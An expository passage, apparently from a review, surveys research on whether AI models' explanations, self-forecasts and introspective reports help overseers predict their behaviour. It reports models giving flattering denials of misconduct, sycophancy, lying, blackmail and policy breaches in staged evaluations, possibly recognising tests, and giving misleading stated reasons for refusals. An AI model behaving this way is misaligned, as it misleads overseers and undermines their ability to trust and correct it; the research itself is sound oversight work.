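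Some honest answers also score as poorly as vague ones on this measure. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option "arbitrarily" because the outcomes were equivalent. If that was true, the explanation could not have helped anyone predict its next choice, and the gain would be zero. To check whether the choice was arbitrary, the researchers would have had to run the dilemma many times and see whether the choice varied.

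Conversely, a vague explanation might improve predictions somewhat. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected a model's answer to change between the two cases. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b, one of the predictors, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. The other four predictors also made this mistake less often with explanations. An explanation might have this effect by making the original answer seem more firmly held, whatever reasons it gives. The study didn't test placebic explanations like those in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, so it can't show how much of the improvement an empty explanation would have produced.

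### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether it mattered which model had written the explanation. In this swap test, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They then measured how well predictors guessed the original model's answer to the second case. They used the top three models from each family and excluded predictors from the same family as the model that had written the explanation.

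| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, other family's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (points) | Share of gain that survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

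One pair of cases shows how a model's own explanation can help people predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. The second case described an employee with a postgraduate education who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's explanation of the first case, but were wrong when they read the other model's explanation.

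The advantage of a model's own explanations is small, but it was statistically significant in all five model families. It also appeared in Gemma 3, whose models don't write a separate chain of thought that they could draw on when explaining an answer. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows that about nine tenths of the gain remains when an explanation comes from a different family of models. This suggests that most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. Many models probably use similar criteria, for example that new employees are more likely to leave. An explanation that mentions such a criterion can be true of the model and help predict it, but still be equally true of many others. Such an explanation may be enough for an overseer who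 wants to know how a model will handle routine cases, but it is much less useful for finding out whether this model has an unusual flaw.

Even the remaining tenth doesn't prove that a model can observe its own reasoning. Training that leads a model to give great weight to job tenure may also lead it to mention tenure whenever it discusses people leaving their jobs. The test also compared each model's explanations with those another model gave for its own answers. An outsider who had studied many of the first model's past decisions might have explained them better.

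Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a comparison closer to that. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same records of how edits to a prompt had changed the behaviour of one of them. The model learning about itself predicted the effects of new edits no better than the other. This is evidence against privileged knowledge, but the models were small and answered only yes or no, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for written explanations.

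Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran another swap test, using questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini was given a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to another about the same passage. When GPT-5 mini was also given Llama 3 8B's chain of thought for the first answer, the rate at which it exactly predicted Llama's second answer rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same chains of thought raised the rate for two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

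Much of this gain probably came from information about the passage. In one example, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. At first it predicted a date. After reading in a chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would not give an answer. The chain of thought nearly answered the second question, which is a form of the leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to correct for.

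Hong and Roth also found that explanations written after the answer helped much less than chains of thought, improving predictions by only about 3 to 4 points. They then tried a method that finds influential parts of the passage by changing the input and observing how the output changes. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model turned the method's findings into more fluent prose, the improvement was only about 2 points, so an overseer who preferred the fluent version would have chosen the less informative one.

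These tests mostly cover ordinary decisions, which familiar criteria can predict fairly well. But overseers often need an explanation because a model has done something strange. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An explanation from Gemma that it had misread the code would have been true, but it would not have helped anyone predict that renaming two variables would nearly eliminate the mistake. A standard explanation of a coding error from another model probably wouldn't have helped either.

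### When people make the predictions

Most of the gains so far come from language models acting as predictors, and the size of the gain depends on how much the predictor can work out without help. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini's gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement (about 23%, compared with 34%).

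People may also gain less from explanations than models do. Three of the researchers on Hase and colleagues' study acted as predictors for 600 cases. How much each explanation helped them correlated only moderately (0.29) with how much it helped the model used as a predictor in the study. One reason was that people could often predict an answer from the question alone when the model could not, so the explanation had less to add.

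In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth showed 28 human volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

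The normalized gain was only about 5%, which amounts to roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. People's confidence rose much more, although this may be partly because they were considering each question a second time. Similarly, explanations in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles made people more confident but no more accurate.

Explanations seemed to help the language models that Hong and Roth used as predictors far more, improving accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and about 30 for a weaker one. These models could decline to predict for lack of information, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses.

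Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But the people in that study had passed a qualifying test and were judging only what an explanation implied. Human and model judges could differ more when predicting what a model will actually do. The gains of 11% to 37% therefore show that explanations contain usable information, but they don't reliably indicate how much of it a human overseer would use.

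The volunteers' written comments suggest that they predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and worse when it contained a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

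## Tests of whether a model's forecast of its own conduct is about itself

An overseer can ask a model to forecast its behaviour instead of inferring it from the model's explanations. For example, they could ask, "If I said I preferred supplier B, would you change your recommendation?" If the model says no, and repeated tests show that it rarely changes its recommendation, the forecast was right. But the forecast may not have relied on any information about that particular model, because anyone who believed that AI assistants usually resist this kind of pressure would have given the same answer.

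### What an outsider would have guessed

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

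In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact. The researchers then showed the description to students who had not read it and asked what it would have added. Their guesses were very close to the mistaken reports of the students who had read it in the extract.

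Nisbett and Wilson also cite experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

If outsiders make the same mistakes in explaining an action as the person who took it, both are probably using the same source. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that both rely on shared theories about what usually causes what. These theories are often right, so people can report their reasons correctly without observing those reasons.

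This evidence supports only limited conclusions about people. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, although they were themselves no better than the participants at guessing what would have an effect. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was cited very widely but no programme of experiments had continued it. Comparison with outsiders is still the right control for a language model, because the model has been trained on a great deal of text about how AI assistants behave and can draw on that, as an outsider would, whenever it describes itself.

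A model with self-knowledge can still make the same forecast as an outsider, because if it behaves like most other models, an accurate self-report and a good generic guess will be identical. Self-knowledge can show only where models differ, and there a model's forecasts should fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. As a generic control, researchers can also ask the same question about AI models in general. If that answer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the original answer gives no evidence of self-knowledge.

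### Nine evaluations and their controls

Blandfort and Pawar applied these controls across nine behavioural evaluations. They tested six small and mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, and a user then insists that another option is correct. For each of the 23 exam subjects in the final test, the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer and asked it to forecast that rate. Because Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, its forecasts could not rank them, and it scored zero. When the researchers showed Llama the actual questions, its forecasts had a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave way, which required no input from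 Llama, had a correlation of +0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

A correlation of 1 means that forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with behaviour, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The correlation does not show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. If a model forecast that it would give way in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases in three subjects, and it actually gave way in 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation would be 1 even though every forecast was 30 percentage points too low.

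The table gives the average correlations across all models and evaluations. The "ceiling" in the last column is the highest correlation possible given the errors in measuring behaviour.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| The same question about AI in general | +0.16 | 0.16 |
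| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| The same items, asked about AI in general | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the same items | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | 0.69 |

A ceiling is needed because even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Suppose a model gives way 30% of the time in some subject. A rate measured from 20 answers will typically miss that figure by about 10 points. If the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the ceiling is:

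$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{15^2+10^2}} \approx 0.83$$

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation that noisy measurement would allow for each model on each evaluation, and left out cases where this ceiling fell below about 0.71. If the ceiling were about 0.83, a correlation of 0.24 would be about 29% of what was achievable. Noisy measurement therefore doesn't explain the poor forecasts.

Showing the model the test items clearly improved its forecasts of its own behaviour, but with those items in view, it did just as well when the question was about AI in general. The generic question's small lead (+0.28 against +0.24) could easily be chance. The +0.35 for other models' answers also calls for caution, because averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors, giving a group an advantage over any single forecaster.

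Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against the behaviour of each of the other models. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the others. The answers therefore fit the model that gave them only slightly better than they fit other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

Models showed no special ability to interpret their own records either, though the records were useful. When the researchers showed models their measured rates in other conditions, the models' forecasts reached +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28. The researchers also had six models read one another's records as well as their own, and the models predicted their own behaviour no better than the others'.

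### How much there was to know

A failure to show self-knowledge means little if the models all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. If *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the ceiling, the estimate is:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

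The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models largely find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaches of an airline's policy. The table shows the correlations on each evaluation when the models saw the test items.

| What the researchers measured | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias between demographic groups | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
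| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Abandoning correct answers under pushback | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking airline policy for a customer | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
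| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die in staged scenarios | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

The evaluation of demographic bias is the most informative of these. Models did no better when asked about themselves, even though about three quarters of the reliable variation was model-specific and each question contained everything the model needed to make a forecast.

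Both airline evaluations look more favourable to self-knowledge, with a model's answers about itself leading the generic question by 0.20. But each correlation is based on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21). Models also saw only the start of each customer conversation, so they had to guess how the rest would go.

One result may reflect a little self-knowledge. A model's forecasts from the test items still correlated at +0.12 with its own behaviour after the researchers controlled for other models' average behaviour. This correlation is hard to interpret, because a forecast can also improve on the average by reflecting a better reading of the questions.

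The generic control might also conceal self-knowledge, because a model asked about "capable AI agents in general" could imagine itself in the situation and report the result as a fact about AI. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote their questions to remove the word "you" from the description of the situation. With test items, every version had a correlation between +0.32 and +0.38 on the data used to develop the methods. Without test items, the generic question no longer did better than the question about the model (+0.06 against +0.07). The generic question therefore isn't reliably better, but naming the model doesn't seem to add anything.

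There was also weak evidence that models' forecasts about other models partly reflected themselves. When models forecast how a named model would do on exam questions, their forecasts matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question may trigger a model's own way of answering it, even when the forecast is about another model. However, this result came from the development data, where exam accuracy had shown an unusually large self-advantage that did not reappear in the final test.

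### Flattering forecasts

Naming the model did change the rates it forecast. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models working from a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given test items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models forecast higher rates for themselves.

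A model's forecast about itself can be more flattering than its forecast about AI in general and still be more accurate. When the behaviour was choosing a wrong answer for extra points, forecasts about AI in general were 31 points too high on average, while forecasts about the model itself were only 2 points too low. Across all the evaluations, asking the generic question removed much of the understatement, but the typical error was slightly larger (27 points against 25), so an overseer can't correct a self-forecast by replacing it with the generic one. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing their test results, which makes it more exploratory than their main comparisons.

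The models seem to treat "would you" as a question about policy. In the rewording experiment, 72% of the original answers about the model itself were exactly 0%, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject to AI in general. A model would write "I would not" about itself but estimate a frequency for AI in general. Making the misconduct more explicit strengthened the denials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first forecast that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time on average. When the description spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its forecast fell to zero.

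When an overseer asks a model to forecast its own conduct, "I would not" is a poor basis for trust. The answer may be a sincere statement of policy, in whatever sense a model can be sincere, but the overseer needs to know how often the model departs from that policy.

### Larger models and other limits

Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable advantage in self-knowledge for frontier models over smaller ones. On four evaluations with enough variation for a comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Where frontier models forecast their own behaviour better, they also forecast other models' behaviour better, which suggests greater general knowledge of AI assistants.

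Some frontier models never misbehaved in the longer tasks involving tools, so there were no differences between situations for them to predict. They may have been safe, or they may have recognised the tests, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

The study covers nine public evaluations and only low levels of reasoning. The split between shared and model-specific behaviour depends on which models the researchers included. A single percentage may also discard useful detail, such as the conditions under which a model would give way. The method cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The researchers tried several ways of making admissions easier, but none worked across models. Before scoring the final data, they recorded 13 predictions, of which nine held, one held partly and three did not.

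A rough test of a model's behaviour can mislead an overseer as much as the model's self-report does. The researchers had another model invent scenarios from the same descriptions, then observed how the models under test behaved in them. The results correlated with behaviour in the real evaluations at only +0.14, although the correlation reached +0.56 on the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

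Other researchers have found much closer agreement between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five models every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised users on where to donate. The correlations between the ranking based on the models' choices and the ranking based on their advice were between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

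The agreement faded as the task moved further from the original question. The researchers told five models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. Even the largest improvement was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though the study could have missed small effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that in one such task, the models' persistence did depend on who would receive the donation.

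Slama and colleagues' result shows that a model's stated preferences can help predict its donation advice, but it doesn't show self-knowledge. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so it isn't surprising that the answers match. The match also doesn't show that the answers are specific to the model. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on a similar experiment, describes the preferences its method found as "generally pretty similar across models", and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 models had some preferences in common when choosing tasks to perform. Another model's preferences might therefore have predicted the donation advice nearly as well, but Slama and colleagues did not report that comparison.

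The same study gives overseers grounds to be wary of the reasons models give for refusing. When three of the models declined to advise on donating to the recipients they liked most, they almost always said that donating was a personal decision. They gave this reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals for the recipients they liked least. In the reading task, models sometimes said that answering would be cheating, though the pattern of refusals suggested that they refused because of the recipient. Either reason would sound acceptable in a single conversation, and the influence of the models' preferences is visible only across many refusals.

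Some studies found clear gaps between what models said and what they chose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models stated coherent preferences, but these did not carry over into their efforts to obtain what they said they preferred. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to care more about other people and the environment when asked directly than their choices in games suggested. That gap is similar in direction to Blandfort and Pawar's flattering shift.

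The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on which answers researchers permit. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values with the choices they made in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between values in the abstract, because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. When models could also answer "Depends" in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and correlations fell to around zero or below. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had to exclude Claude from a similar analysis because Claude gave too many neutral answers. "Depends" may be a fair answer to a hard dilemma, but if a model gives it every time, an overseer can't test whether the model's choices match its stated values.

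Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and then tested their behaviour under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. They checked whether a model's behaviour matched its stated intentions more closely under the settings where those intentions were stronger.

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
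|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The agreement on sycophancy vanished when the questionnaire and the behavioural test took place in separate conversations, so that the model could not see its earlier answers. Its questionnaire answers stayed fairly stable but its behaviour changed, so seeing the answers had apparently affected how it behaved. An overseer who asks a model whether it will defer to users and then tests it in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of the question. On implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to be fair went with more stereotyped responses, whether or not the model could see its answers. The evidence for self-reports is strongest on honesty. But when Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only two of the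 11 models showed reliable agreement across separate conversations.

Another test is whether models' self-descriptions match the differences between them, because a description that fits every AI assistant can't show which is most cautious. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing too readily. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary responses. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. For caution, which people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

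The models gave highly consistent answers from one run to the next, but this consistency did not indicate accuracy. Talkativeness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. Contreras also had language models rate the responses. For how helpfully models engaged with users, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with those ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the self-reports only against an AI judge could have concluded that they were accurate.

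### Explaining one decision and forecasting many

These results seem to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour slightly better than another model's do. The difference may be due to the tasks. To forecast how often it gives way to users, a model has to summarise its behaviour across many conversations it can't see, rather than explain a single decision it has just made.

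Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its activations have to contain the information that determines its response, but that when it is asked how often it gives way across hundreds of prompts, its activations need not represent that rate. The rate results from how the model works, much as a person's walking speed on different surfaces results from their body without being recorded in it. In line with this, the two researchers found that fine-tuning could teach models to predict single responses without improving their forecasts of rates.

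This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Blandfort and Pawar's models saw the test items, they made a separate forecast for each one, and the researchers averaged the forecasts. That is close to a single-case task, yet the self-advantage was only 0.02. The more important difference may be that Mayne and colleagues' models were explaining a decision they had already made, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's were predicting future ones.

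The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage, and they had thousands of pairs of cases to detect it. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's correlations are based on 7 to 33 conditions, and their uncertainty is compatible with a lead of up to 0.03 over the generic question. The studies use different scales, so we can't tell whether Blandfort and Pawar would have detected an advantage the size of Mayne and colleagues'.

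A direct test would give the same models both tasks with the same cases. Each model would decide a case and explain its decision and, in a separate conversation, forecast its decisions on a set of similar cases. Predictors would use either the explanation or the forecast to guess the model's decisions in other cases from that set, with other models' explanations and forecasts as controls. If the difference between the tasks is what matters, a model's own explanations should beat the controls by more than its own forecasts do. If the advantage is the same for both, the studies probably differed only in their sensitivity.

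Blandfort and Pawar propose two further experiments to help locate the difficulty. The first would show a model all the items in a condition together, ask it to forecast an overall rate, and compare that forecast with the average of its forecasts for individual items. If the overall forecast were less accurate, that would suggest that models have trouble adding up many cases. The second would have a model write an answer to each item before forecasting its behaviour on that item. If its forecasts improved, the researchers would still have to show the same trial answers to another model. If the other model could use them just as well to forecast the first model's behaviour, the first model's improvement most likely also came from seeing a sample of that behaviour.

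## Tests of what models say about their inner states

An overseer can check a model's forecast against what the model later does, but usually has nothing to check its description of an inner state against. Suppose the model in the supplier case explains its change of mind by saying, "I noticed a kind of pull towards B." No later recommendation could contradict this, because the pull might have been weak or might have passed. The model could also have learned to write such sentences from its training text.

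As with explanations, a model's answers can be consistent without being informative. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of Qwen2.5-7B in some runs but not in others, and asked the model in every run whether anything had changed. The model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so its answer had a likelihood ratio of 1 and provided no evidence about whether the computation had been altered.

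To test a model's reports about its inner states, researchers need to know what state the model is in without asking it. One way to do this is to create the state themselves.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey did this by adding known concepts to the activations of Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added the pattern while the model was answering:

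$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* stands for the model's normal activations at that layer, *v* for the pattern and *α* for the strength of the injection. In control trials, the model received the same prompt without the injection.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported a thought before mentioning the concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where a model works out the answer from its own writing. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

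Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. It often missed weaker injections. Under stronger ones it stopped describing the concept as a thought, and after an injection of "dust" it responded that it could see a speck of dust. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

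Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injected concept and named it. When the concept was "constellations", Opus 4.1 added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing, but any writer thinking of constellations could have supplied those details.

The experiment also produced vague replies. After an injection of "secrecy", Opus 4.1 wrote, "It feels like there's a pull toward considering what stays unexamined or unspoken." On its own, this sentence would fit several of the other 49 words, including "memories", "masquerades" and "illusions". The reply pointed to the right concept only because it also suggested concealment and privacy.

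A vague question made the answers less informative too. When Lindsey asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes 42% of the time when a concept had been injected and 20% of the time when none had. A yes was therefore only 2.1 times as likely with an injection as without one, and only two of the 50 replies to injections suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

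### Noticing something and knowing what it is

A vague answer can be enough to report that something is odd, but not to name the concept, so later studies measured the two abilities separately. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process both images and text, showing them a blank grey image during the main test. The table gives results for four models. Lederman and Mahowald's figures are the highest found at any layer and exclude incoherent replies.

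| Model | Study | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |

A ranking based only on how often the models reported an injection would put Qwen3-VL-8B above Gemma, even though Gemma named the injected concept more than nine times as often.

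When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have resembled those concepts, but they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. "Apple" is a specific answer, but the models gave it for so many different concepts that it is nearly as uninformative as a vague one.

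Injecting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so naming the concept correctly doesn't prove introspection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked for this by injecting concepts and asking only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. Of the five other models, four named it less often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word, and one could not follow the instructions for the comparison.

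Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but when the injection had been in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance but not its content, and that it names the correct concept mostly because the ongoing injection makes that word more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation inside Gemma 3 27B and reached a compatible result. Detection and naming relied on largely separate mechanisms, with naming in later layers.

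However, there is some evidence that models can detect their own inner states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model to pick the concept from a list. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's activations near the last layer carried 1.66 of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify the concept every time. These activations indicated the correct concept almost every time when it was "programming" and 89% of the time when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread".

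So information about the content can survive after the injection stops. But the researchers read these choices from the activations, and the signal weakened in the final layers. An overseer who saw only the model's answers would therefore learn less. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the injection may have left the concept's word more probable without the model recognising anything.

Specific reports can also be plausible and false. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma pictures without injecting any thought, and with a reworded prompt it reported an injected thought for 93% of them. It reported "temptation" for a picture of an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. When they did inject a thought, the rate of correct reports fell from about 35% with a plain grey image to 3% with a picture of an unrelated object (on a slightly looser measure than the one in the table).

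### What a yes or a no shows

Injections can also make a model seem to detect them simply by making it more likely to say yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect strong injections with up to 97% accuracy, after a correction for its general preference for "no". But the injections increased its tendency to say yes by the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so its apparent detections were no evidence of introspection.

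The same model did much better on a test where a bias towards answering yes could not help. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that three small models could locate an injection among ten positions better than chance. Neither task required the model to know what the concept was.

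Larger models mostly pass the check with unrelated questions but can still fail subtler controls. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether a different model had received an injection. For injections at many of the layers, it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so they based their later experiments on the layers where the two rates differed. Similarly, in the generic control for forecasts, naming the model in the question added little.

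Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an injection into their activations from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two apart. Their reports may mean only "something here is unusual", which an overseer could sometimes see by reading the prompt.

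Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models predicted labels derived from their activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input text did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without access to their activations.

Denials are no more reliable. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into Opus 4.1, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Macar and colleagues suspected that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests. At the same injection strength, this raised the share of injections Gemma reported from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. But training can also make reports more accurate. Before developers trained Gemma to act as an assistant,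 it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

The prompt also affects the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when nothing was injected. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. An overseer who gets a "no" therefore can't tell whether there was nothing to report or whether another prompt would have produced a different answer.

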